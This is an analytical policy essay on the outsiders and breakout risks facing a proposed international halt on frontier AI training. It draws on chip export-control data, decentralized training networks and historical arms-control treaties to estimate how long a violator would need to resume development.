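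The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even if Huawei's production rose a hundredfold by 2027, it would be less than half of Nvidia's output. It also warns that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give the country more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

These ratios matter in a race, but much less if the leader has stopped. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's own chips and holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, xAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At half of peak speed, it could complete 5 × 10^26 FLOP in just under five months, and in about seven hours it would pass the threshold above which the MIRI draft bans training. Real training would take longer, because Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about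 to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds the software for Chinese chips unstable and poorly documented. But according to the same analysis, Chinese developers should be able to train on these chips, at higher cost, when they can't get Western ones.

A coalition without China could slow Chinese development but not prevent it. Chinese companies could also sell AI chips to other countries that refused to sign, or build data centres there. If China joined, the coalition would include nearly everyone who can make the chips, and outsiders could buy them only on the black market. Chinese production would then become a breakout risk, because China could keep making chips after leaving the agreement and no foreign supplier could stop it.

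### Firms that move or ignore the rules

A developer that dislikes the agreement could send its weights abroad in minutes and its staff within months, but could not move its data centres. Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, where the government could cut the power to a firm that ignored the rules. A developer that moved would need a host country that already had the hardware or could still buy it.

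A developer that moved its code and staff to a permissive country with 100,000 H100s already running would take between 12 and 32 months to produce a new model at 10^27 FLOP. This uses the assumptions of the earlier worked cases, with a month or less of preparation and no need for secrecy. Further training of a model it already had would be much quicker, so controlling the model weights in its home country is more urgent than controlling the firm's later purchases.

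Members could also close their markets to the firm, as MIRI proposes in discussing non-parties. Most AI revenue comes from those markets. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A firm that had to leave the United States would therefore struggle to fund frontier development from sales alone.

The cryptocurrency exchange Binance is a partial precedent for using market access to put pressure on firms without a clear home country. It was founded in China, moved repeatedly and for years claimed to have no headquarters, but it wanted American customers. In November 2023 it pleaded guilty to US criminal charges and agreed to pay more than $4 billion. Market pressure would do less against an AI developer funded by a rich government, because the developer would not need customers.

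A relocated firm could rent chips in a member country instead of importing them. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites a Reuters review of more than fifty Chinese tender documents that found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking restricted American chips through cloud services. The paper also cites reports that Microsoft's Azure customers in China kept using OpenAI's models after OpenAI had barred the country. Under the MIRI draft, rented chips would sit in monitored data centres, where inspectors would look for forbidden training regardless of the customer. Scher and colleagues add that members could ban rentals to outsiders.

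### Groups that publish or train together

Most of the strongest downloadable models come from companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek. These companies have offices and staff, and the Chinese government could order them to stop, so they would be outside the agreement only if China were. Other groups pool machines that belong to many owners. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes their aim as building collectively owned open models that can rival the leading commercial ones.

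Their largest models are far from doing so. The table compares the compute used to train several open models with the estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, released in July 2025.

| Model | Who trained it | How many times more compute Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | approved participants over the internet | 8,000 |
| Consilience | approved participants over the internet | 1,700 |
| Covenant-72B | anyone with suitable hardware, over the internet | 1,000 |
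| Marin 535B (planned total) | an open research project on linked racks | 190 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot, a company | 90 |

The gap in ability is also large. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 would score about 98 on its Capabilities Index, roughly level with an Alibaba model that has 1.5 billion weights. Grok 4 scored 147 and Kimi K2.5 148. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, finds the most promising results for models with a few billion weights. It calls for standard comparisons of the cost of training on scattered machines with the cost in a data centre.

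Covenant-72B is the best example of how such a group recruits and polices its members. Lidin and colleagues trained it on Bittensor, a blockchain network whose participants earn rewards for supplying computing power. In each round, a program called a validator tests how much each participant's update reduces the model's errors on a small sample of text. It combines the high-scoring updates, scaling each one so that no participant can dominate the result. A participant gets a negative score if its update helps more on random text than on the text it was assigned, which discourages copying. Each round includes slightly more participants than training needs, so the network can quickly replace anyone who drops out.

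This design makes it hard to stop the project by removing individual members, but the project depends on enough people finding the rewards worthwhile. Participation during the run was lower than planned, so the team had to extend the training schedule to reach its target amount of text.

Epoch AI calculates that, at recent growth rates, training over the internet would take about five and a half years to match the scale of frontier runs, but it doubts that growth will last that long. The volunteer project Folding@home attracted 280,000 GPUs at its peak, and Bitcoin attracted far more hardware because it pays people to take part. Epoch AI values the Bitcoin network's equipment and infrastructure at about $30 billion, enough to build an AI data centre that could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. An open group could reach that scale only if its rewards drew a comparable investment.

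The MIRI draft would restrict these groups even at a fairly small size. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, equal to about 18 H100s, which is above the draft's limit of 16 H100s for an unmonitored cluster. The draft also counts chips in different places as one cluster if their owners link them to work together. This rule would be harder to enforce against smaller participants. A thousand participants with 16 H100s each would own hardware worth about $500 million in total. If the trend in Epoch AI's data held at that number of sites, they could complete 10^25 FLOP in about eight weeks.

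Coalition members could put pressure on the companies a network relies on, such as the firm that stores its updates and the exchanges where participants sell their rewards, but they could do nothing about a model that was already public. Lidin and colleagues released the finished Covenant-72B, along with versions saved during training, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them.

### Weakening restraint from behind the frontier

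An outsider could damage an agreement without coming close to building superintelligence. MIRI worries that members would secretly conduct forbidden research in countries without inspectors, and that this possibility alone would make them distrust one another. Researchers who moved there would take scarce skills with them. Outsiders could also develop better chips and algorithms, so inspectors would have to find smaller clusters.

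A developer outside the agreement would not pay for monitoring or stay below a ceiling, so it could offer cheaper or better services. Companies in member countries could then urge their governments to leave, and companies elsewhere could urge theirs not to join. MIRI adds that a firm that pushed close to superintelligence would keep the profits but could never pay for the damage if it lost control of its AI.

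Small countries have another reason to stay out. Members need to watch every state outside the agreement, and each member's share of the cost is greatest at the start, when there are many outsiders and few members. This would be most expensive for poorer countries with small intelligence services.

Whether one refusal leads to others depends on how many outsiders each government will tolerate. Suppose ten countries have many chips and one refuses to sign whatever happens. If a second would leave once one country was outside, a third once two were outside, and so on, all ten would end up outside. If the most nervous of the remaining nine would instead tolerate one outsider but not two, all nine would stay. A small benefit that persuaded the most nervous country to stay could therefore save the whole agreement, which a larger benefit to a country that was never going to leave would not do.

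### MIRI's case for a partial coalition

MIRI argues that the coalition does not need every country if it controls AI chips, the factories that make them and cloud access to them. Nvidia and other American companies design most AI chips, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that TSMC makes almost all the leading ones. The United States, China and their allies could refuse to sell chips to anyone else.

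The draft does this through a presumption of denial, under which members would normally reject sales of AI chips and AI chipmaking equipment to non-members. Members would also track exports to non-members of other chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, which include many ordinary processors. MIRI expects outsiders' chips to wear out and become obsolete without new supplies. However, if a stock of 300,000 chips lost a tenth of its remaining chips each year, in line with the failure rates assumed earlier, more than 150,000 would still be left after six years.

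Countries that joined the agreement would get access to the coalition's data centres for permitted uses, and richer members would give poorer ones technical support and help with costs. Countries that stayed out would face import bans on AI services and, if necessary, wider trade sanctions. MIRI expects these incentives to matter most for countries that already have many chips, because most of them depend heavily on trade with the United States or China.

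If an outsider still moved towards superintelligence, members could escalate from sanctions to cyber operations, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. A state that attacked would have to publish its reasons, name its targets and state what would make it stop, though it could delay doing so for security reasons. The draft forbids using such an attack to seize territory or change a government, and the leading powers would review the attack afterwards.

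Detection would be weaker outside the coalition because only members would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the leading powers ordering an inspection. Elsewhere, the coalition would depend on satellites, spies and whistleblowers. The draft encourages members to help with this but doesn't oblige them to.

### What export controls have achieved against China

American restrictions on chip sales to China, which began in October 2022, are the closest real test of denying a country chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. It combines two methods, one tracing chips as they leave legitimate supply chains and the other counting sellers and sales inside China. Every smuggled chip has to leave a supply chain and then find a buyer, so the two totals should agree, and they overlap substantially. Both methods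 involve judgement. For example, the first starts from public allegations in 2024 and 2025, which Epoch AI scales down for false claims and up for undetected cases.

China's customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Legal trade could explain part of the gap, because goods often travel through a third port and the two countries may then record them differently. If the whole gap were smuggled H100s at 2025 prices, it would amount to about 96,000 chips.

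Dodge and Hochberg also mention three men whom Singapore charged with fraud in February 2025 for allegedly misleading Dell and Supermicro about the destination of servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote the part of their article that contains these examples, but the Singapore charges and the Reuters review are public record.

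The controls have still had an effect. Nvidia said in late 2023 that China and a few other restricted markets had been supplying 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. Estimates of China's current share of world compute range from about 10% to 14%. Nvidia would probably have sold China far more without the controls, although Chinese firms also had less money to spend than their American rivals.

Governments could enforce a halt more strictly than they enforce the current chip controls, since they would track each chip from the factory and China would be helping to enforce it instead of buying chips. But an outsider would need only 100,000 chips for a dangerous project, about one-third of Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the number leaked to China.

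### The nuclear treaty's outsiders

There have been states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty since it took effect in 1970. The treaty allows five states to have nuclear weapons, and four others have acquired them.

| State | Position under the treaty | Help from abroad | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | never signed | French reactor | about 9 years from starting the reactor to a first weapon, around 1967 |
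| India | never signed | Canadian reactor, American heavy water | 14 years from running the reactor to its 1974 test |
| Pakistan | never signed | stolen European centrifuge designs, Chinese assistance | over 10 years from its 1972 decision to weapons-grade uranium |
| North Korea | joined in 1985, left in 2003 | Soviet research reactor, Pakistani centrifuges | under 4 years from leaving to its 2006 test |

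These cases partly support MIRI. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. A treaty with a few determined outsiders has held for more than half a century, and most of the outsiders' neighbours did not follow them. The main exception is Pakistan, which pursued the bomb largely because of India.

Israel and India had their reactors before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed, with equipment from countries that later joined it. Nearly all the world's AI chips would similarly predate an agreement. Supplier countries set up a formal group to coordinate their nuclear export controls only after India's nuclear test. In 2008 they let India buy civilian nuclear technology although it had not signed the treaty, so by waiting, India got much of the benefit of membership while keeping its weapons.

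North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how MIRI's proposed withdrawal rules could fail. The treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in 1993, suspended it one day before it took effect, and claimed in January 2003 that only one more day was needed. Its reactor had started up a few months before the country joined the treaty, and it built its plutonium extraction plant while it was a member. MIRI's rules are stricter on paper, with 12 months' notice and a duty to surrender equipment, but a government that wanted to leave in order to build superintelligence would have strong reason to ignore them. Scher and colleagues concede that UN sanctions did not stop North Korea.

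On MIRI's own view of the danger, an AI agreement would also need a better record than the treaty's. A nuclear-armed state outside the treaty adds to the risk of war, but the world has lived with four of them. Scher and colleagues regard even one superintelligence built outside the agreement as comparable to a large nuclear war.

The treaty's origins raise doubts about who would join an AI agreement. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan, seeing it as a way to preserve American dominance. Some of the studies that Hatz reviews conclude that the later treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other's weapons and saw a shared interest in stopping other countries from getting them. A club that denied chips to everyone else could provoke the same objection, and critics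 cited in Hatz's review warn that it would deepen global inequality. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), which Hatz discusses, tries to meet this objection by proposing to share AI's benefits broadly while denying chips to non-participants.

### Where denial and coercion could fail

Dodge and Hochberg would reject the coalition even with China in it. They expect China to sign and then ignore the rules at home, while American courts enforce them on American companies. They compare this with Germany's breaches of the Versailles Treaty, which other governments knew about and did not punish. The same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign, so in their view inspectors have nothing useful to count. They want the United States to act alone in denying its adversaries chips, software and cloud access.

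Dodge and Hochberg's alternative relies on the same chip industry bottlenecks as MIRI's. They cite estimates that the advantage from these bottlenecks has a half-life of five to ten years, with ten years possible only under good enforcement. MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades, so denial alone would probably stop working before the halt ended. This strengthens the case for bringing China in, since Chinese production is the most likely way the advantage would erode. But if Dodge and Hochberg are right that China would cheat, its membership would give the coalition false confidence.

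Better algorithms would weaken denial sooner. A project that needs 100,000 H100s today would need only about 3,700 after three years if the compute required kept falling threefold a year. MIRI accepts that outsiders' research could eventually cancel the coalition's hardware advantage but expects this to take many years for a state with few chips. That seems reasonable if members stop publishing new methods, since an outsider could otherwise use those methods without doing the research itself.

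The risk of war also limits the use of force. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor but chose to negotiate, partly because a war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery. North Korea had not yet tested a nuclear weapon. It now has nuclear weapons, as do India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia, and an attack on a data centre in any of these countries could start a nuclear war. The draft asks members not to treat a justified attack as aggression, but the country under attack would not have agreed to this.

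## Keeping the ability to resume as insurance

Sanctions and military threats may not stop a determined outsider, so even a government that fully intends to comply has a reason to stay ready to resume frontier development. The other parties then have to judge whether the chips, people and files it keeps are insurance or the first stage of a violation.

### Why a compliant party stays ready

The most obvious motive for keeping the ability to resume is doubt that rivals will comply. According to *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010), the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn wrote in 1960 that complete disarmament would lead states to hide a few weapons in case others did the same. A few hidden warheads matter little between states that have thousands, but they could be decisive if nobody else had any. Similarly, a low limit on AI training makes a small secret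 project more threatening, so a government that complies gains more from being able to respond quickly.

Governments also prepare in case an agreement ends. Suppose members could leave on 12 months' notice and keep their hardware. A government that needed 18 months to restart would begin training six months after a rival that had stayed ready, even if it started preparing on the day the rival gave notice.

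Readiness also brings influence. After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice hurried to Tokyo to reaffirm the American alliance. Ford argues that Japan's ability to build its own bomb makes Washington especially eager to give such assurances. Under Plan A, the influence could be more direct. In that scenario, governments ban a training method when most of them, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. A critic of the AI Futures Project objects that the plan has no other procedure for settling disputes. A country that could restart within weeks would presumably have more bargaining power than one that needed years.

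Hedging can also make restraint easier to accept. In 1994 the Clinton administration adopted a nuclear policy of "lead and hedge", under which the United States cut its deployed warheads but kept many of them in storage. The Bush administration, for which Ford worked, wanted to replace part of that store with factories able to make new warheads, and Barack Obama's 2010 review also favored this approach. Without this insurance, Washington might have agreed only to smaller cuts. An AI agreement that demanded the destruction of every means of resuming could drive away governments that would have signed a looser one.

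### What AI insurance would look like

Since nearly every party with large data centres would have some latency, inspectors would have to look for signs that somebody was cultivating it.

| What the party keeps | Innocent reason | Value in a breakout | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres for permitted uses | Customers want AI services | The chips can also train models | Faster links between racks than the services need |
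| Experienced teams | Safety research and other civilian work | No need to rehire | Rehearsals for very large runs |
| Stored weights | Safety research or public services | Training can continue from an existing model | Files that are useful only for further training |
| Research just inside the limit | Cheaper permitted models | Methods are already tested | A series of runs that mainly predicts results above the limit |

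These signs are weak evidence, because each can have an ordinary explanation. Models whose weights are split across many chips need fast links even to serve the public. A laboratory that saved a model during training may also have saved the running averages that the training method uses, and may simply never have deleted them. Developers routinely train several small models to predict how a larger one will perform, and they use the same method to choose the best design for a small one. Under the MIRI draft, a laboratory could truthfully apply for approval of each such run separately.

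A government that keeps the ability to resume only as insurance may do the same things as a future violator, up to the moment the violator decides to break the agreement. The government itself may not know which it is. After a change of leader or a crisis, it could break the agreement with capacity it had kept as insurance for ten years, without buying any chips. An inspector who correctly judged its original motive could therefore still be wrong about the danger.

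### Insurance and cheating under earlier treaties

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned conscription, tanks, military aircraft, submarines and the General Staff. Soldiers had to serve for 12 years and officers for 25, so that Germany could not build up a trained reserve by passing large numbers of men through the army. Hans von Seeckt, who led the army from 1920 to 1926, used these long terms to train soldiers for jobs one or two ranks above their own, so that the small army could supply the leaders of a much larger one. The General Staff carried on its work as the Truppenamt, or Troop Office.

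Other preparations clearly broke the treaty. German pilots trained at a secret school at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union from 1925, and tank crews later trained near Kazan. In 1922 German shipbuilders, including Krupp, set up a design office in The Hague, where engineers kept up their skills by designing submarines for foreign navies. In February 1935, after 13 years of this design work abroad, builders laid the keel of Germany's first new submarine. In March, Hitler announced conscription and an army of 36 divisions, although the treaty allowed only ten. Britain agreed on 18 June that Germany could have submarines again, and the first entered service 11 days later.

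The same plan included both the lawful training of sergeants to command companies and the unlawful school at Lipetsk. The Allied inspectors left Germany in early 1927. Ford cites David Kay, a former UN weapons inspector in Iraq, who says that Allied inspectors ignored evidence of German violations. Kay thinks officials tend to avoid finding violations when doing so would force governments to make choices they dislike. A government deciding whether a rival's data centres were insurance would have the same incentive to believe that they were.

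The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it does not expressly ban factories that could make them. The Soviet Union kept several plants that could switch from civilian products to weapons in wartime. Ken Alibek ran the one at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan in the 1980s and later moved to the United States. He wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that the plant could make 300 tonnes of anthrax within 220 days of an order from Moscow. He also recalled that he and his colleagues never believed President Nixon's 1969 announcement that America was giving up biological weapons.

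Stepnogorsk went well beyond insurance, because its staff developed an anthrax weapon there. A plant kept ready but never used would have been harder to judge. In December 1991 Alibek toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and found disused buildings where the United States had once made biological weapons. He saw no sign of a current programme, but by his account the official report claimed there was one. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 dealt with this problem by requiring members to declare their chemical weapons factories and destroy or convert them. That is much harder to require of data centres, because nearly all of them already have a peaceful use.

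The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the best evidence about parties that mostly complied. It capped the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers at 525,000 each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. With a few exceptions, the signatories stopped building such ships for ten years, and a later treaty extended the halt to the end of 1936. Britain laid down two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day the treaties allowed it.

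Japan hedged more elaborately. It built submarine support ships designed to be converted into aircraft carriers. Converting one of them, the *Taigei*, was supposed to take three months, but the work began in December 1941 and took nearly a year, partly because the engines needed replacing and an American air raid damaged the ship. Japan also built its Mogami-class cruisers with 6-inch gun mountings that could be swapped for 8-inch ones, and it made the swap after the treaties lapsed. The treaties banned building a battleship as large as the *Yamato* but not designing one, and Japan's navy asked for designs for what became that ship in autumn 1934, a couple of months before Japan gave notice that it would leave.

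Japan and Italy cheated as well as hedged, understating the weight of some of their ships. But rivals who believed the planned conversion time for the *Taigei* would have overestimated Japan's readiness by a factor of almost four. Similarly, an inference fleet whose owner claims it could start training in two weeks may need two months.

### Can the ability to rebuild deter?

If everyone will hedge anyway, an agreement might make use of the hedging. The first proposal to do this was the American Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, which preceded the Baruch Plan and called for an international authority to run all dangerous nuclear plants. The report accepted that no authority could defend a plant against the country around it, so it proposed spreading plants among the major powers. If one country seized its plants, the others could then seize theirs. This reasoning assumes that every country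 would need about the same time to make a bomb, and that everyone would notice soldiers taking over an international plant.

Jonathan Schell, an American writer and disarmament campaigner, extended the idea in *The Abolition* (1984). He argued that because nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons, a state that secretly rearmed would soon face rearmed rivals and gain nothing lasting from cheating. In the phrase Ford quotes, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint". Schell's proposed treaty would allow and regulate preparations for rearming, and permit defences against the small, untested force a violator might assemble. He insisted that the capacity to rebuild must be able to survive a first strike.

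How quickly states could rebuild was a weak point from the start. A reader defending Schell in The New York Review of Books in October 1984 took the plan to require rearmament in about a month. The British scientist Solly Zuckerman, who had reviewed the book, replied that no country could do that after getting rid of all its weapons. If he was right, a state that had cheated undetected for a year would be the only one armed for much longer than a month.

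Later proposals shortened the delay by letting states keep more of the weapon. In a 1993 RAND study, the major powers would retain a few warheads and plan to rebuild hundreds or more within months. In *Virtual nuclear arsenals* (1995) and a book he edited in 1997, Mazarr developed the idea of keeping weapons only in parts. By Ford's account, states could reassemble a few dozen within days or weeks.

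The strongest attack came from the economist Thomas Schelling, who had helped to create the theory of nuclear deterrence and had raised the problem in 1962. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, argued that having the bomb is a matter of degree, best described by how many weapons a government could produce by what date. Enough plutonium for one bomb would fit in his freezer, so a responsible government would keep some hidden and assume that others had too. Once war looked likely, each would rush to rebuild first. The first to finish could bomb its rivals' nuclear facilities or demand that they stop, and would call either act self-defence. Knowing this, every state would keep its rebuilding plans on high alert and choose its targets in advance. Schelling allowed for one peaceful way out, a hurried agreement for all sides to rearm together to a small, inspected minimum.

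| Position | Time to rebuild | What rivals would see |
|---|---|---|
| International plants in several countries (1946) | similar for everyone | a government seizing a plant |
| Schell's weaponless deterrence (1984) | about a month, on one reader's account | a violation, early enough to match it |
| Virtual arsenals (1990s) | days, weeks or months | reassembly, before it gives anyone a lead |
| Schelling's objection (2009) | possibly weeks for a practised state | perhaps nothing, or a deliberately visible rush |

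Faster rebuilding shortens the time during which a cheater is the only armed state, which supports Schell, but it also means that a race could be over before diplomats had met, which supports the other side. Mazarr thought a race would be fairly safe because no government would plan to fire weapons as soon as it had reassembled them. Ford finds this unconvincing, since a state that was losing a war and briefly had the only bombs might ignore its own plans. He adds that a dismantled arsenal has more weak points than a submarine at sea, because an attacker could stop the rebuilding by hitting the factories, the storage sites or the transport between them.

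Another reply is that being first may not be worth much. Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, argues that a handful of nuclear weapons can destroy cities but cannot easily defeat armies. He writes that states that had agreed to disarm would already have accepted this and prepared a conventional response to violations. He also thinks only the United States and Russia could hide enough material to matter. His argument assumes that governments that were calm when they signed would stay calm in a crisis, which seems optimistic.

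Schell later conceded in *The Power of Abolition* that if a great power such as Russia broke the agreement, other countries could do nothing to stop it except rearm. He wanted disarmament to continue with steps "below zero", which would presumably reduce the ability to rebuild that he had once relied on. In a 2012 Brookings paper, Michael O'Hanlon calls for clear rules on when major powers might rearm after a violation. Such rules would distinguish a lawful response from a second breakout, but only if governments agreed on whether the first had happened.

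### A short lead in AI

If two parties can both resume, the leader's advantage is the difference between their breakout times plus the time the follower takes to notice and decide to respond. If both need six months and the follower starts three weeks late, it finishes three weeks behind. Equal breakout times would not reassure them if a three-week lead mattered. For example, if the new model tripled the speed of the leader's research, the leader would do nine weeks' worth of work at the old pace before the follower had a comparable model. The tripling is hypothetical, but any large speed-up gives whoever moves first an advantage.

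People who have argued over Plan A disagree about how much a short lead matters. The critic estimates that American models are perhaps eight months ahead of Chinese ones and doubts that anyone knows whether such a lead would bring dominance. A member of the AI Futures Project answered that a gap of a few months could be fatal. On the critic's view, both countries could safely wait and check a suspicious report, whereas a potentially fatal gap would put each under the kind of pressure Schelling described.

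Rivals would also have less to see. The critic points out that nuclear deterrence relies on radar that detects launched missiles, and that each side knows the other has it. The equivalent warning for AI might be a panel of experts who disagree about whether a system is dangerous. Customers would notice if data centres were openly converted, but a lead gained through better methods might show no sign. In an older passage reproduced by Isegoria, Schelling made the related point that a nuclear force that can survive without reacting at once gives its owner time to check whether an alarm is false.

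Copies of weights and code do well on that test of survival because they are easy to scatter, but a large training run needs data centres that an enemy can find and hit. Some strategists want data centres to stay vulnerable. Hatz describes a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure would deter any country from trying to dominate. Schell's approach depends on each country's means of rebuilding being safe from attack, so an agreement could hardly rely on both ideas for the same data centres.

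Latency is also far from equal. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China, so if each used the same fraction of its chips, a training run that took China seven months would take the United States one. Following the logic of 1946 would mean moving compute to China until the two were closer, which Washington would be unlikely to accept. In a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues, which Hatz cites, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, so equality might not bring calm either.

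Ford quotes warnings that as more states prepare to rebuild nuclear weapons, others will prepare in response, and that states will then compete on how fast they can rebuild instead of on the weapons themselves. Under an AI agreement, states and firms might compete to build software that can switch an inference fleet to training overnight. Each improvement would be lawful, but it would leave everyone less time to respond if a party resumed development.

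### Why firms hedge

Unlike states, firms keep the ability to resume mainly to make money when the limit ends. A firm does not need to match a rival's violation to protect itself, because it can report the rival to the government that enforces the limit.

An AI firm's shareholders have paid for chips and data centres because they expect growth, often with borrowed money or long leases, and directors who scrapped them would have to explain the loss. Firms would also lose little ground to each other under a halt that binds them all, but the first to restart could take customers and staff from the rest. Each would therefore want to be slightly readier to restart than its competitors, even if all of them supported the halt.

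How much a firm spends on staying ready to resume depends on when it expects to restart. Suppose, using invented figures, that it pays 200 researchers $1 million a year each to stay together, and believes that restarting three months ahead of its rivals would be worth $4 billion. Keeping the team is worth the money if the chance of a restart within the year is above 5%. By the same reasoning, a firm would spend heavily on staying ready in a six-week or two-year pause and much less in one with no end in sight. A government that keeps hinting at an early end encourages firms to stay ready.

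American shipbuilders faced a similar choice under the naval treaties. The Philadelphia yard of William Cramp & Sons closed in 1927, and when the navy paid to reopen it in 1940, it built submarines much more slowly than yards that had stayed open. Three other shipbuilding companies tried to weaken the limits by paying a lobbyist, William Shearer, who worked against an agreement at the 1927 naval conference in Geneva. The public found out in 1929, when he sued them for more money.

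Harald Müller, a German disarmament scholar whom Ford cites, fears that virtual arsenals would preserve institutions with an interest in preventing full disarmament. AI firms with idle training clusters would have a similar interest, and far more money for lobbying than a weapons laboratory has. They would also be easier to watch than a government, since listed companies have to tell investors what they own and plan, and employees can leave and talk. That advantage disappears if a firm is hedging for its government, as Krupp's engineers did in The Hague, because the government that should punish the firm would be protecting it.

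## How much breakout time makes restraint last

Governments can tolerate a rival that stays ready to resume as long as they would have time to respond if it did. The condition is

breakout time > time to detect + time to decide + time to act

If inspectors needed four months to find a secret project, governments another month to agree on what they had found, and the response a further month to take effect, breakout would have to take more than six months for the response to come in time. In the earlier worked cases, a state with 100,000 uncounted chips needed 14 to 47 months, which leaves plenty of time. An actor that openly restarted 500,000 chips needed 2.5 to 7 months. Governments would notice an open restart in less than four months, but deciding and acting would still take two months, which is most of the 2.5-month lower estimate.

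The deadline for stopping a violation is the moment when someone can copy the finished weights. Daley points out that inspectors get no warning if they discover a run only after the violator has trained and copied the model. Destroying the data centre at that point would slow further training but would not get the model back.

### How long each step takes

In four past cases, one government secretly built or deployed something that others considered a threat or a treaty violation. The delays varied widely, based on the commonly accepted dates.

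| Case | From the start to clear evidence | From the evidence to a response |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962 | about 5 weeks | 8 days to the announcement of a blockade |
| Syria's secret reactor | about 6 years | about 5 months to an Israeli air strike in 2007 |
| Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk | about 4 years | 6 years until Moscow admitted in 1989 that it broke a treaty |
| Russian cruise missile banned by a 1987 treaty | about 5 years | about 6 years until the United States left the treaty in 2019 |

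The difference came from how immediate the danger was, not from the quality of the evidence. American satellites photographed the Krasnoyarsk radar clearly in 1983, but it posed no immediate danger, so the two governments could argue about its purpose for years. Kennedy's advisers expected the missiles in Cuba to be ready within days or weeks. A training run slightly above a limit would harm nobody by itself, so some ministers would treat it like the radar even if others considered it as urgent as the missiles.

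Daley expects technical doubts to prolong such arguments. In the debate over a nuclear test ban, opponents pointed out that a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion. The effect was real, but its importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and each side stressed the assumptions that helped its case. Opponents of an AI agreement could raise similar doubts by pointing to scattered training or better algorithms. Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it, so that they have less to decide in a crisis.

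A few leaders can decide quickly. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, contrasts the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took three years to negotiate and two more to implement, with the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which about fifteen people made the main decisions in thirteen days. The post guesses that an American government determined to act on superintelligence would need two to four weeks to get an initial deal done, which would allow about three months to reach a better one. These guesses are about making an agreement, but the same few people would have to decide how to enforce it.

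How long other members need to act depends on the response they choose. A government that had kept its chips and staff could restart its own training within days or weeks, while sanctions usually take months to have an effect. MIRI's draft lets members use force only if sanctions and asset restrictions prove ineffective. That order makes sense when breakout takes years, but when it takes months, members could run out of time before they are allowed to use force. An attack on a data centre could work faster than sanctions and would also lengthen the breakout. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, researchers heard of an attempted attack on one component of an American AI data centre that, had it succeeded, would have put the whole site out of action for months.

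Detection is the least certain step. Inspectors at declared sites would have to begin with physical visits and cameras. Most other verification methods still need years of research, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. No one has measured the detection delay for undeclared sites. One reader of Plan A put the chance that spies would uncover a secret project above 70%, but did not say how soon.

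A large secret project could finish its main training run before spies had worked out what the project was. In *Additional research for Plan A*, an online discussion of the scenario, a reader cites a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for such a project, and a reply notes that this does not yet account for the chance of detection. At half of peak speed, that many chips could complete 10^27 FLOP in about 16 days. Other governments would have to find the project earlier, while the violator was still gathering chips or building the site.

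### A proposed margin of two to three years

In September 2026, shortly before Trump and Xi met, a supporter of an AI pause proposed a minimum breakout time of two to three years. Negotiators would choose the breakout time first, then set the permitted level of AI low enough that a skilled, well-funded team starting from it would need that long to build dangerous AI. The proposal defines dangerous AI as AI that can improve itself without human help or enable biological attacks on people.

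The author argues for such a long margin because estimates of AI breakout time could be badly wrong, as each AI model speeds up work on the next. The author would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one and get four months. The true figure should be at least a year, in the author's view, partly because many organisations hold top-level meetings only once a year.

In both examples, the estimate is three times too long. If errors can be that large, a two-year margin might be only eight months, below the author's own minimum. The reasoning therefore supports a three-year margin but not a two-year one.

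A breakout time of three years may be out of reach. The author thinks that fully self-improving AI is only one to two years away at the current pace, and that open models trail closed ones by six to eight months. If every closed frontier model were deleted, a violator working at the industry's present speed would be about 18 to 32 months from fully self-improving AI, or 16 to 28 months using Epoch AI's average gap of four months. The remaining time needed to reach three years would have to come from taking away chips. The author suggests that halving the permitted number of chips might compensate for allowing a somewhat stronger model, but offers no measurements to support this.

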